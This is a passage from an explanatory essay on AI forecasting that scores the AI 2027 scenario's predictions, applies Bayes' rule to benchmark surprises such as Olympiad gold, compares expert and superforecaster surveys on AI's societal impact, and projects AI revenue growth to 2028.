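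The best-known forecast on the fast side is *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. The project's own follow-up from early 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put progress on the scenario's quantitative measures at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that pace, an event that the scenario placed two years after publication would take about three years (24/0.65 ≈ 37 months).

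The 65 percent is an average of very different measures. The AI Futures Project later explained that its estimate for one of them, how much AI sped up programmers in early 2025, had been too high from the start, so part of the apparent delay comes from an error about the starting point, not the rate of change. Revenue, however, is ahead of the scenario, as one of the scenario's writers noted in a reply on the website Second Thoughts.

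*AI 2027* is also hard to score because it gives a scenario rather than a probability. Eli Lifland, one of its writers, acknowledged in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that a vaguer story would have been more likely to come true. He said its overall timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. A median date should turn out too early about half the time, so if the predicted events came late, that would be weak evidence that Kokotajlo was overconfident. To judge that, we would need the probability he gave to each of the other years.

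### Benchmark surprises and economic booms

The tournament's superforecasters gave Olympiad gold a 2.3 percent chance, and it happened. By Bayes' rule, how much this result should change a forecast of an economic boom depends on how much more likely gold was if a boom is coming than if one is not. The result doesn't show by itself that people who give a boom a 2 percent chance are just as wrong.

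Suppose a superforecaster in 2022 gave the boom in the running example a 2 percent chance. If he thought Olympiad gold by 2025 had a 5 percent chance if the boom was coming, and a 2.3 percent chance overall, the result should have raised his estimate for the boom from 2 percent to 4.3 percent (2 × 5/2.3). If he thought gold was about equally likely with or without the boom, the result should not have changed that estimate, however much it surprised him. He may have given gold a low probability only because he misjudged how hard Olympiad problems are for a language model.

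Benchmark results are evidence only about capability, so surprising results should mainly move forecasters who doubt the technology, not those who doubt the economics. They are also imperfect evidence of capability. Epoch AI points out that the tasks in RE-Bench are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike research on a program with millions of lines of code. A system can therefore beat human experts on the benchmark without being able to automate that research.

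A long run of faster-than-expected AI progress is a reason to distrust forecasts that depend on slow progress. If an economist gives rapid progress a 14 percent chance, and people with similar views have repeatedly underestimated benchmark results, she should probably raise that figure. She has no comparable record for judging whether to raise the chance of fast growth once the capability exists.

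The institute's panel has slightly raised its expectations of AI's effect on society. The panel rates that effect on a scale from Nate Silver, a writer on statistics, which puts electricity at level 8 (technology of the century), agriculture at level 9 (technology of the millennium) and the rise of humans at level 10. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the experts' average expectation for AI by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

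In the 2026 survey, the experts gave AI a 35 percent chance of reaching level 9 or 10 by 2040. In the separate survey by Karger and colleagues, AI experts' forecasts implied only a 1.4 percent chance of growth above 10 percent in the late 2040s. The two answers don't strictly contradict each other, since agriculture took thousands of years to change the world and a technology can matter enormously without a spurt in GDP. Still, a planner who saw only one of the surveys would prepare for a very different future depending on which it was. The question format probably affects the answers too, because people may find it easier to compare AI with agriculture than to write down a growth rate they have never seen.

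Revenue is a more direct measure of economic impact than any benchmark, and the 421 forecasters of 2025 underestimated it more than anything else they forecast. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year, from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion, while many of them had expected it to double or triple. However, $30.4 billion is only about 0.1 percent of US GDP, and some of it came from customers in other countries. Revenue can also grow without any gain in productivity, because customers spend less on something else.

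If revenue doubled every year from the end of 2025, it would reach about $240 billion by the end of 2028, less than 1 percent of US GDP. If it kept growing 4.8-fold a year, it would reach $3.4 trillion, roughly a tenth of GDP. A forecaster who writes down her probabilities for end-of-2028 revenue now can score them in early 2029, whereas she may have to wait until the end of 2047 to score the running example.
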